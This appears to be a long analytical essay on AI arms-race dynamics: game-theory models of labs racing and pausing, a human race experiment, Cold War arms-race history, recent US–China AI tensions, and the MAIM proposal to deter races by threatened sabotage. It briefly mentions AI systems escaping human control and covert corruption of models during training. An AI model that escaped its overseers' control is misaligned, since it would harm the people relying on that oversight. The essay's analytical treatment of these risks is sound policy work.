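The formulas for the most decisive race show how large the effect could be. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a laboratory is actually 0.3 ahead of its rival. If it knows this, it chooses safety of 0.6, leaving a 40% risk of disaster. If it thinks the rival has hidden most of its progress and is only 0.1 behind, it chooses safety of 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. If it thinks they are level, it takes no precautions.

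An even higher estimate of the rival's progress does less harm. If the laboratory believes it is at least 0.5 behind, the formula sets its safety at 0.5, because it no longer expects recklessness to win the race. An overestimate does the most damage when it makes a comfortable lead look like a tie. Effort in the basic contest was likewise highest against an equal rival.

### When both sides can see who has stopped

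In these models, a state chooses its level of safety once, and the race then runs to its end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that decide when to stop. Each improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, that risk disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

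If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends once the proportional gain in profit from going a little further, with the rival's technology frozen, no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. At that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. Each firm therefore knows that its rival will follow if it stops first, so neither goes further.

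The limit can still be dangerously far away. In one example, the risk of disaster per unit of time starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, and the firms stop no later than

T = (1/0.4) × ln[(0.3 + γ/2) / 0.2],

where γ measures how strongly a technological lead raises a firm's share of the market. If each firm gets half the market whatever it builds (γ = 0), they stop at about 1.0, having run a 22% risk of disaster. If γ is 1, the limit moves to about 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms go all the way to it, by which time the chance that disaster has struck is 78%. Perfect information about the rival lets the firms stop, but it doesn't make them stop early.

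### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Now suppose each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the risk of disaster continues too. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop still exist.

Fudenberg and Koh work out an example with an extremely dangerous technology. Taking one unit of time as a year, firms that race would on average meet disaster after a year. Their payoffs, as multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, are:

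| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never does | 0.74 for the one that stops |

With these payoffs, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 years. Firms that are sure of each other's rationality can stop even with very poor monitoring, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. With shorter delays they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the point where they would stop with perfect monitoring. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

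### Three zones of trust

The result changes if each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a sane rival that was convinced the technology was safe would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational in the model's sense, and so willing to stop if the other side does.

There are two ways for rational firms to stop. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow. Stopping first takes more trust when the average monitoring delay is two years:

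| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Both rational firms stop immediately, or neither ever does |
| Above 17.4% | Two rational firms probably stop; at 50% trust, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4% |

In the low-trust zone, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would much rather stop. Neither can find out that the other is rational, because a rational firm with so little trust races just as a crazy one would. A worst-case assumption about the rival's willingness to stop sets trust at zero, which is in this zone no matter how good the monitoring is. Even if a firm could see immediately that its rival had stopped, it would need at least 4.7% trust in this example to be outside the zone.

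Those low percentages depend heavily on the example, which assumes a discount rate of 0.1 a year. The paper's own conditions would require a rate of at least 0.25 for these profits. At a rate of 0.3, the same formulas give boundaries of about 19% and 47%. More impatient firms need more trust because they care less about the years of safe profit that stopping would protect.

Firms also need more trust to stop when the technology is less dangerous. If the yearly hazard in the original example falls from 1 to 0.6, firms never stop unless trust is above about 38%. AI rivals disagree about the danger, and the one that thinks it is small will need the most trust before it stops.

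Faster monitoring can make an agreement to stop harder to keep before it makes it easier. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain day. Either can break the agreement by continuing until it has proof that the other stopped. If proof takes two years on average, waiting for it lowers a firm's payoff against a rational rival from 10 to about 5.5, because the firm keeps running the risk of disaster in the meantime. If proof takes six months, the payoff falls only to about 8.1. Faster monitoring therefore gives each firm more reason to wait for proof, and if both wait, neither stops.

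Very fast monitoring offers another solution, because a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. With trust at 8.3%, an agreement to stop together can work if the average monitoring delay is longer than about 2.3 years. Between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below seven months, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing until it sees a stop, so it is no longer certain that two rational firms will race forever. A modest improvement in satellite coverage or inspections could therefore leave rivals with very low trust worse off, while a large one would help them.

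### Pacing without an agreement

Two months later, after Amodei's call for pacing, the same economists studied firms that can slow down and speed up again (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026). In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which a pause doesn't remove until safety research catches up. Firms that pace stay at the level safety research can handle.

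Let profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard above the safety level is constant, the possible equilibria depend on how it compares with two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. The extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk, even when both firms race.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm prefers that both pace, but races if it expects the other always to race.
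- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing isn't. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

If α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 1% and 2% at 90% of top speed. Patient firms also have more reason to choose pacing if the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because they care more about the higher risks later in the race.

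Even when pacing is an equilibrium strategy, firms will race if capability is already far enough ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much risk in the meantime. Slowing down is therefore easier to sustain if firms start before the gap gets large.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In another version, Fudenberg and Koh have each firm keep a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and rivals see only deployed models. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices and responds. The rival can't close that lead, because both firms are then developing at top speed. A longer deployment lag increases the lead and makes racing in secret more tempting.

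With the same values of α, β and g, and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing:

| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Longest lag compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

In this example, the known American release delays of about three and a half to seven months would be short enough for pacing to hold whenever the hazard was at least 6%. At 5.5%, the longest workable delay falls to about five months, so a delay like GPT-4's could break the arrangement. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so a short delay makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

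One remedy is to let outside evaluators track internal models before release. Fudenberg and Koh mention the evaluation group METR as an example. Such tracking would shorten the time a firm could race undetected, even if the firm didn't release anything sooner. It would do little about a secret state program that never let the evaluators in.

The model also assumes that an internal system creates neither profit nor risk until it is deployed. That is doubtful for AI. A laboratory can use an unreleased system in its own research, which would encourage secret racing, but the system can also cause harm inside the company, which would discourage it.

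### How people behaved in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these incentives on people. They recruited 471 participants online and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did.

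Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that had gone furthest won a bonus worth £2, or shared it in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

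Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. The difference between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

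The clearest pattern, found in a later exploratory analysis, was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the participant's first choice in the game, the p-value was 0.11. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that did not separate these cases also found slightly more unsafe choices among participants who were ahead, though the difference was not significant at the 5%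 level.

So the experiment is much better evidence that people imitate a reckless rival than that they act from a general fear of falling behind. Even then, the rival's recklessness may not have caused theirs, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game. Participants also always saw their opponent's progress, and an accident hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to hidden progress or to a disaster that would harm everyone.

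### Why the models disagree

In these models, a bigger reward for being slightly ahead makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find this when rivals hate to lose, Emery-Xu and colleagues when small leads decide the race, and Fudenberg and Koh when market share depends heavily on technology. In each case, rivals can take risks that both would avoid if they could trust each other to do the same.

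The models differ most on whether it helps to see what a rival is doing, largely because they consider different kinds of information. In the two models where teams choose their safety once, the information is about who is ahead before they choose. A team that learns it is in a close race can only respond by taking more risk. In the models with stopping and pacing, the information is about what the rival does during the race, and each side can respond. Seeing a rival slow down gives a firm a reason to slow down too, and fear of being seen discourages it from secretly speeding up.

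*Racing to Ruin* has a zone where better monitoring does harm, because firms wait to check whether their rival is the kind that never stops. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such zone, because both of its firms are known to be rational. Better monitoring is therefore more reliably useful between rivals who each already believe the other would accept a slowdown.

The models also differ on whether a wide gap is safer than a close race. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that know they are far apart compete less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. It finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state won't do this unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a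 wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. A lead of several months could therefore reduce the danger when the rival is a company but increase it when the rival is a government that expects to be conquered.

The severity of a disaster compared with losing matters just as much. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster at full enmity is no worse than the rival's success, so the weaker team has nothing to lose. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the shared harm from a disaster can exceed the value of a safe victory. Racing has a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model and a complete pause has none, so a state may prefer to pause out of self-interest.

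Most of these results depend on the assumption that caution can remove the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher risk makes firms stop sooner because stopping ends the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous forever once somebody has built it. A firm then stops only if going further would make the danger grow fast enough. In this case, a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race because the firm has less of a future to protect. A laboratory that believed its rival's hidden model was already likely to cause a disaster would have less reason to hold back its own.

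## How two cautious sides can drive each other to race

In most of these models, each side acts on a belief about its rival, but between real rivals those actions also change the beliefs. A government that restricts chip exports as a precaution against a secret AI program may frighten its rival into building faster and hiding more. The first government then feels its worry was justified, even if the rival had no secret program to begin with.

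Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both countries did, they would have spent a lot of money for no advantage. The memo favored building and, as Jervis noted, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

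Jervis thinks the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a country would suffer if it held back while a rival went ahead. A country that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, while a more vulnerable one may act on the first ambiguous sign. In the debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, the two sides could agree about Soviet progress and still disagree about the program. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected a Soviet lead to be catastrophic.

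### The spiral model and the deterrence model

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes two opposite accounts of how states provoke each other, which Jervis set out in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state then decides the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way.

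In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. An aggressive state takes them as weakness and demands more. When the other side finally stands firm, the aggressor doesn't believe it is serious and goes too far.

Each model's remedy worsens the problem that the other model describes, so a government has to judge which situation it is in. Firmness is safer when the rival knows that it is an aggressor or that its demands are illegitimate. It is also safer when the rival is strong, because a strong rival is likely to think its threats won the concession, and when the concession would help the rival take more later. Conciliation is safer when the rival only wants to keep what it has or sincerely believes that its demands are fair.

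For AI chips, these conditions conflict. China is strong, and chips that train better models could help it gain further advantages, which favors firmness. But if Beijing regards buying chips as ordinary trade, it will see a ban as unprovoked hostility.

Governments often misjudge how threatening they look. They know their own motives and assume that the rival knows them too, so they mistake a frightened reaction for unprovoked hostility. But Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one kind of spiral that grows out of the security dilemma even though each state knows that its precautions threaten the other.

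### What rational states learn from each other's arms

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked whether suspicion could grow between fully rational states. In the model, each state either is greedy or wants only security, and either trusts or fears the other. Neither knows whether the other is greedy or whether the other fears it. Kydd found that when one state arms, the other can rationally become more afraid, because greedy states are more likely to arm.

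When a government sees its rival arm, how much more afraid it becomes depends on how many peaceful states it thinks would also have armed. Suppose it starts with a 30% chance that the rival is greedy, and believes a greedy rival would certainly arm. If half of peaceful rivals would arm out of fear, seeing the rival arm raises the chance that it is greedy to 46%. If 90% would, the chance rises only to 32%. Fear can spiral without any bias, but bias can make the spiral much steeper. A government that doesn't realize how frightening it is might think only 10% of peaceful rivals would arm, and then the same evidence raises the chance to 81%.

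A peaceful state can also reassure its rival by not arming. Kydd found that weak states, and states that arms races and war would badly hurt, are especially likely to do this. The gesture has to carry some risk, because a greedy state would also make a risk-free one. But if the risk is too great, a peaceful state won't make it.

The rival must also be able to see the restraint. Empty shipyards show that a country isn't building battleships, but a country that decides against a secret AI program looks the same from outside as one that has hidden its program well, so it gets little credit for holding back.

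### A numerical arms race

Suppose two rivals start with no weapons, and once a year each adjusts its stock to 10 units plus 0.8 of its estimate of the other's. If the estimates are accurate, the stocks stop growing when

x = 10 + 0.8x,

which gives 50 units each. If each side overestimates the other by a fraction k, the stocks settle at

x = 10 / [1 − 0.8(1 + k)],

as long as 0.8(1 + k) is less than 1.

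| Each side's estimate of the other | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% too high | 84 | 218 | 250 |
| 30% too high | 120 | 1,527 | No limit |

With a 20% overestimate, each unit one side adds leads the other to add 0.96 units, which leads the first to add about 0.92, and so on. Each reaction is only 4% smaller than the last. With a 30% overestimate, each reaction is 4% larger than the last. The reactions grow whenever the overestimate exceeds 25%.

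One accurate side is enough to stop this race. If only one side overestimates its rival by 30%, its stock settles at 121 and its rival's at 107. The accurate side still builds more than twice as much as it would against an equally accurate rival.

Whether the race ends also depends on the kind of error. If both sides always add 10 units to their estimates instead of a percentage, their stocks settle at 90. The race can be endless if the margin for hidden weapons grows with the rival's visible stock, but a fixed margin only raises the level at which stocks settle.

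The example leaves out budgets, which would eventually stop even the third race. It also leaves out the possibility that a government might discover its estimates were too high, although it probably wouldn't scrap what it had already built. Real states also don't react by a fixed fraction. In the basic contest model, a player far behind its rival cuts its effort.

The 10 units that each side builds regardless of its rival could come from a defense industry that wants contracts, or from fear of a third country. If that number rose to 20, each side's stock would reach 100 even with accurate estimates, and an outsider who saw only the totals might blame exaggerated fear.

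### McNamara and the missiles with several warheads

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, practiced worst-case planning and described where it led. In December 1962, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he told President Kennedy that his recommendation on nuclear forces was to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". If both sides in the numerical example doubled their requirements, each would add 1.6 units for every unit the other added, and their stocks would keep growing.

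By late 1966, the Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow and a second system, called Tallinn after one of its locations, at 22 or more sites. US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara acknowledged that the agencies knew very little about Tallinn's interceptor and that the overall scale of the Soviet effort was a matter of conjecture. Even so, he wrote that the United States must plan its forces "on the assumption" that some sort of missile defense would protect the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s.

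The planned American response included MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The memo listed three warheads for each new Minuteman III missile and faster development of the Poseidon submarine missile.

McNamara opposed a large American missile defense because the Soviet Union would have to respond with more missiles and the United States would be no safer. He expected Moscow to react to an American defense much as he was reacting to a possible Soviet one.

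In a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, McNamara said, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" (McNamara 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*, published by atomicarchive.com). American forces on alert already carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and by his count 400 would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In the same speech he warned that each side's actions, and even its "realistically potential actions", triggered reactions by the other. He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said that it fueled the arms race.

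The Soviet missile defense that the United States feared never came. Tallinn turned out to be an anti-aircraft system, and a 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defenses on both sides. But the United States had already put MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and it kept them. The Soviet Union deployed its own on land in about 1975 and at sea in 1978. According to a review in South Asian Voices, the Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that American MIRVs pushed the Soviet Union to develop them.

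### Did internal politics matter more?

Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* argues that the United States did not develop MIRVs to get through Soviet defenses. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and wanted each missile to cover several. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird testified the next year that funding had begun before the United States knew about the missile defense system around Moscow.

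MIRVs also helped McNamara in disputes with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted a missile defense and many more missiles. He could use MIRVs to argue that a defense wouldn't work, and to cover more targets without buying more launchers. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* describes how Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger later worried about the outcry from the Pentagon and Congress if they gave MIRVs up.

Officials' explanations are unreliable evidence for either side. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), Laird called MIRVs "a needed hedge" against Soviet missile defense in 1985. That is hard to reconcile with his 1969 testimony. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that the United States would not deploy MIRVs without a Soviet defense to overcome, although it had already been deploying them for four years.

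The dates are better evidence, and they show that American MIRVs did not begin as a reaction to the Moscow system. But they don't rule out a reaction to a defense that the Soviet Union might build, and the physicist Richard Garwin recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs for this reason. The military wanted them so that it could hit more targets. Fear of a hidden or future defense probably helped the program win approval and grow, but the United States might well have built MIRVs without it.

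The speech had a similar mix of causes. After warning that each side reacts to the other's buildup, McNamara announced a limited missile defense against China. *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin, 1972) calls the speech the most puzzling event in the story and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation. Congress had already voted money to prepare for a missile defense, and the Joint Chiefs had asked for one.

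Some critics reject the idea of an American-led action-reaction race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the United States was not the first cause of arms races and that others did not match its restraint. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, observed that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down. Wohlstetter's record of low American forecasts also fits poorly with a race driven by constant exaggeration. These are good objections to the claim that every action produces an equal reaction, but they don't show that reactions never happen, and McNamara's memo documents a planned one.

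### Signs of the loop between Washington and Beijing

For AI, the best-documented part of this cycle is Chinese alarm about American models that China cannot use. In his September article on AI threats, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. A security minister has reasons to stress foreign threats, so Chen's article is better evidence of what he wants officials to prepare for than of what he privately believes.

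Bloomberg's unnamed sources described similar fears in private. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that reporting, says that officials in Beijing see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and question why Anthropic denies China access for ordinary purposes. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model could not reassure Beijing in Kydd's sense, because it kept the capability in American hands, which an aggressive US government would also want.

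The evidence that this fear has led to new Chinese programs is weaker. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, reported in June that Chinese security companies and state universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter threats like Mythos. It describes both defensive and offensive work. That is a reported reaction, but far short of a national crash program to build a frontier model. Two days later, Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported that a new Chinese model matched Mythos at finding software weaknesses and that the US government was concerned. This may not have been a further step in a race, because the model's developers may have started before they had heard of Mythos. Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking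 tests a few weeks later also give reason to doubt that Chinese models in general had caught up.

Beijing's new secrecy has a different documented motive. Since early 2026, the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, it began requiring some executives' spouses and children to get permission to travel abroad too. InternetUA, again summarizing Bloomberg, reports that officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered it to undo. The restrictions were therefore partly a reaction to an American company's purchase, not to a feared weapon. China had also long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and university researchers, according to the South Korean report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정,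 2026).

In July, officials met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their technology. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, describes Beijing as mirroring an American crackdown. The two policies look alike, but two governments that both fear theft could arrive at them separately. Whatever the motive, fewer Chinese researchers will meet foreign colleagues. American analysts will then plausibly be able to rule out fewer hidden Chinese capabilities and will raise their worst-case estimates, though this is an inference.

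Reactions to American trade measures are easier to document because governments announce them. After Bessent threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures". Bloomberg's sources said officials were drafting options, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. The effect of export controls on China's chip industry is harder to isolate. The controls gave Chinese laboratories a strong reason to buy domestic chips, but Beijing had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022. Some of China's current chip effort therefore resembles the 10 units that each side in the numerical example would build anyway.

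President Trump has publicly cited China as a reason not to restrain AI companies. Discussing possible new controls in July, he told reporters that the United States did not want to limit its companies and suddenly find itself in second place. He also had other reasons to favor light regulation, so it is unclear how much this argument affected the decision.

Both governments were doing more than preparing for the worst. Bloomberg's sources said in August that Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic and wanted a "mutually beneficial" approach in AI talks before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September.

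## When assuming the worst is justified

Because rivals react to each other's precautions, a precaution can do more harm than the threat it was meant to meet. Let *p* be the probability that a hidden capability is real, and *L* the loss that a response would avert if it is. The response has a direct cost, *C*, and a chance, *q*, of provoking the rival into doing harm, *H*. On average, it is worth making when

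*pL* > *C* + *qH*.

The right-hand side is the same whether or not the capability exists, because a government pays for its response and may frighten its rival either way. *L* counts only the loss that the response prevents. If a rival's victory would mean a loss of 1,000, and a crash program would cut the chance of that victory from 50% to 40%, *L* is 100.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret program. Racing to build a stronger model would avert a loss of 100 if the program is real, so the expected benefit is 10. But the race would use resources worth 3 and have a 30% chance of provoking harm of 40, so the expected loss is 3 + 12 = 15 and the race isn't worthwhile. A quiet hedge, such as repairing vulnerable software, would avert only 60 of the loss, for an expected benefit of 6. It is still worthwhile because it would use resources worth 2 and have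 a 5% chance of provoking the same harm, for an expected loss of 2 + 2 = 4.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *q* for AI. The table gives the value at which each input, changed alone, would reverse the answer:

| Input | The race becomes worthwhile | The hedge stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the capability is real | Above 15% | Below 6.7% |
| Loss averted | Above 150 | Below 40 |
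| Direct cost | Never, even if free | Above 4 |
| Chance of provoking harm | Below 17.5% | Above 10% |
| Size of that harm | Below about 23 | Above 80 |

Even when the race is worthwhile, the hedge may be better. The race's net gain is 100*p* − 15 and the hedge's is 60*p* − 4, so the race is better only if *p* is above 27.5%. A government that knows only that the program's probability is between 7% and 27% should still hedge. A planner who assumes the worst sets *p* at 100% and races. At the 1% of Cheney's doctrine, even the hedge would lose 3.4 overall (0.6 − 4).

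Assuming the worst does little damage if the response would be worthwhile at any plausible probability of the worst case, and the most damage if the response looks worthwhile only because of that assumption.

### Pessimism about the rival alone

Selective pessimism means assuming the worst about a rival but not about one's own technology or the rival's reaction. In the example, a government that doubles *p* to 20% to be safe finds that racing gains 20 and loses 15. If it is equally cautious about provoking its rival and doubles *q* too, the loss rises to 27. Racing loses more than it gains whatever number both are multiplied by, because the expected harm from provocation was already larger than the expected gain. The hedge is still worthwhile with both doubled, since it gains 12 and loses 6.

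Much of Katzke and Futerman's case against racing is an objection to this habit. In their example, there is a 10% risk that the United States loses control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States does not. Suppose those figures are best guesses, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 2% to 40% for the first risk and 5% to 30% for the second. Using the high figure for China and the best guess for the American system gives 30% against 10%, a strong case for building. Using the high figure for both gives 30% against 40%, so the United States should hold back.

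Treating both dangers alike doesn't always favor restraint, since the low figures, 5% and 2%, again favor building. But published guesses about the technology's danger are high. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, takes a 75% chance of catastrophe from a forecasting group's scenario for development at full speed, and uses 25% as a lower case. Neither figure is a measurement. Still, a planner who insists on the worst case about China's chips has no obvious reason to use the lower one.

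People who fear a rival's victory more than an accident can reply that the two disasters are not equally bad. If the United States considers a Chinese victory more than a third worse than losing control, it should build even with both high figures. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Anyone who relies on this reply should say how much worse they think a defeat would be.

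Another reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a US lead would leave time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes China would not attack first and the US government would use its lead for safety work. The paper finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended.

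### How much each response protects and provokes

| Response | Protection if the rival is stronger than it looks | What might provoke the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence | Indirect: it helps a government choose among the others | Spies who steal methods as well as count chips |
| Securing model weights | Strong against theft, none against the rival's own research | Security so tight that the rival can't see what is being built |
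| Defensive preparation | Good against attacks that defenders can foresee | Defenses that would stop the rival from retaliating |
| Reserve capacity | A faster restart if the rival breaks ahead | Chips that could also power a secret sprint |
| Faster development | Potentially the most, if the leader keeps control | Fear of defeat, leading to a race or an attack |
| Sabotage threats | Could stop a dangerous project before it is finished | Attacks on projects that were harmless |

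The cost test can show how much better intelligence is worth. Without further information, the best choice in the example is to hedge, which gains 2 on average. A government that could learn the truth would race in the 10% of cases where the program was real, gaining 85 each time, and do nothing in the rest. Its average gain would be 8.5, so perfect information is worth up to 6.5. A search that finds 60% of real programs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent rivals is worth about 2.4, and much less if the result comes too late to act on.

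Defensive preparations are usually the least likely to provoke a rival. Repairing a hospital's software, for example, threatens nobody. But a missile defense can frighten a rival that relies on its missiles for safety, as McNamara understood. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* favors AI that helps defenders, though it says more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance toward them. It also recommends sharing safety research, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

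Reserve computing capacity is more provocative to a rival than it seems. In Gan's model, two countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. When the pause begins, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. Two years later, the follower would need 5.7 months, although neither country has a better model than before. Each may regard its own chips as insurance and the other's as preparation for cheating. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues more generally that one side's reasonable hedge can look like aggression to the other.

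A government can also try to make its other responses less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not threaten its rivals' existence even if it had AI that made this easy. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests, as one such signal, a rule in the AI's specification against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a country that had since become unbeatable. Public warnings need care too, because officially naming AI facilities as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes.

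### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang had made his claim about DeepSeek's chips a few weeks earlier. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

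The attacks would escalate. A state might first covertly corrupt a model during training, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. Under the proposal, states would also discuss which projects they would attack, build data centers away from cities, and let rivals observe enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the clearest example of a project that would justify sabotage: a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human researchers.

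Three analysts at RAND objected that the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it also refused to talk, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

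*Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual sabotage has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides. But if projects become too well protected for covert sabotage or cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles remains, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that a system of mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

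Delaney breaks the proposal into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
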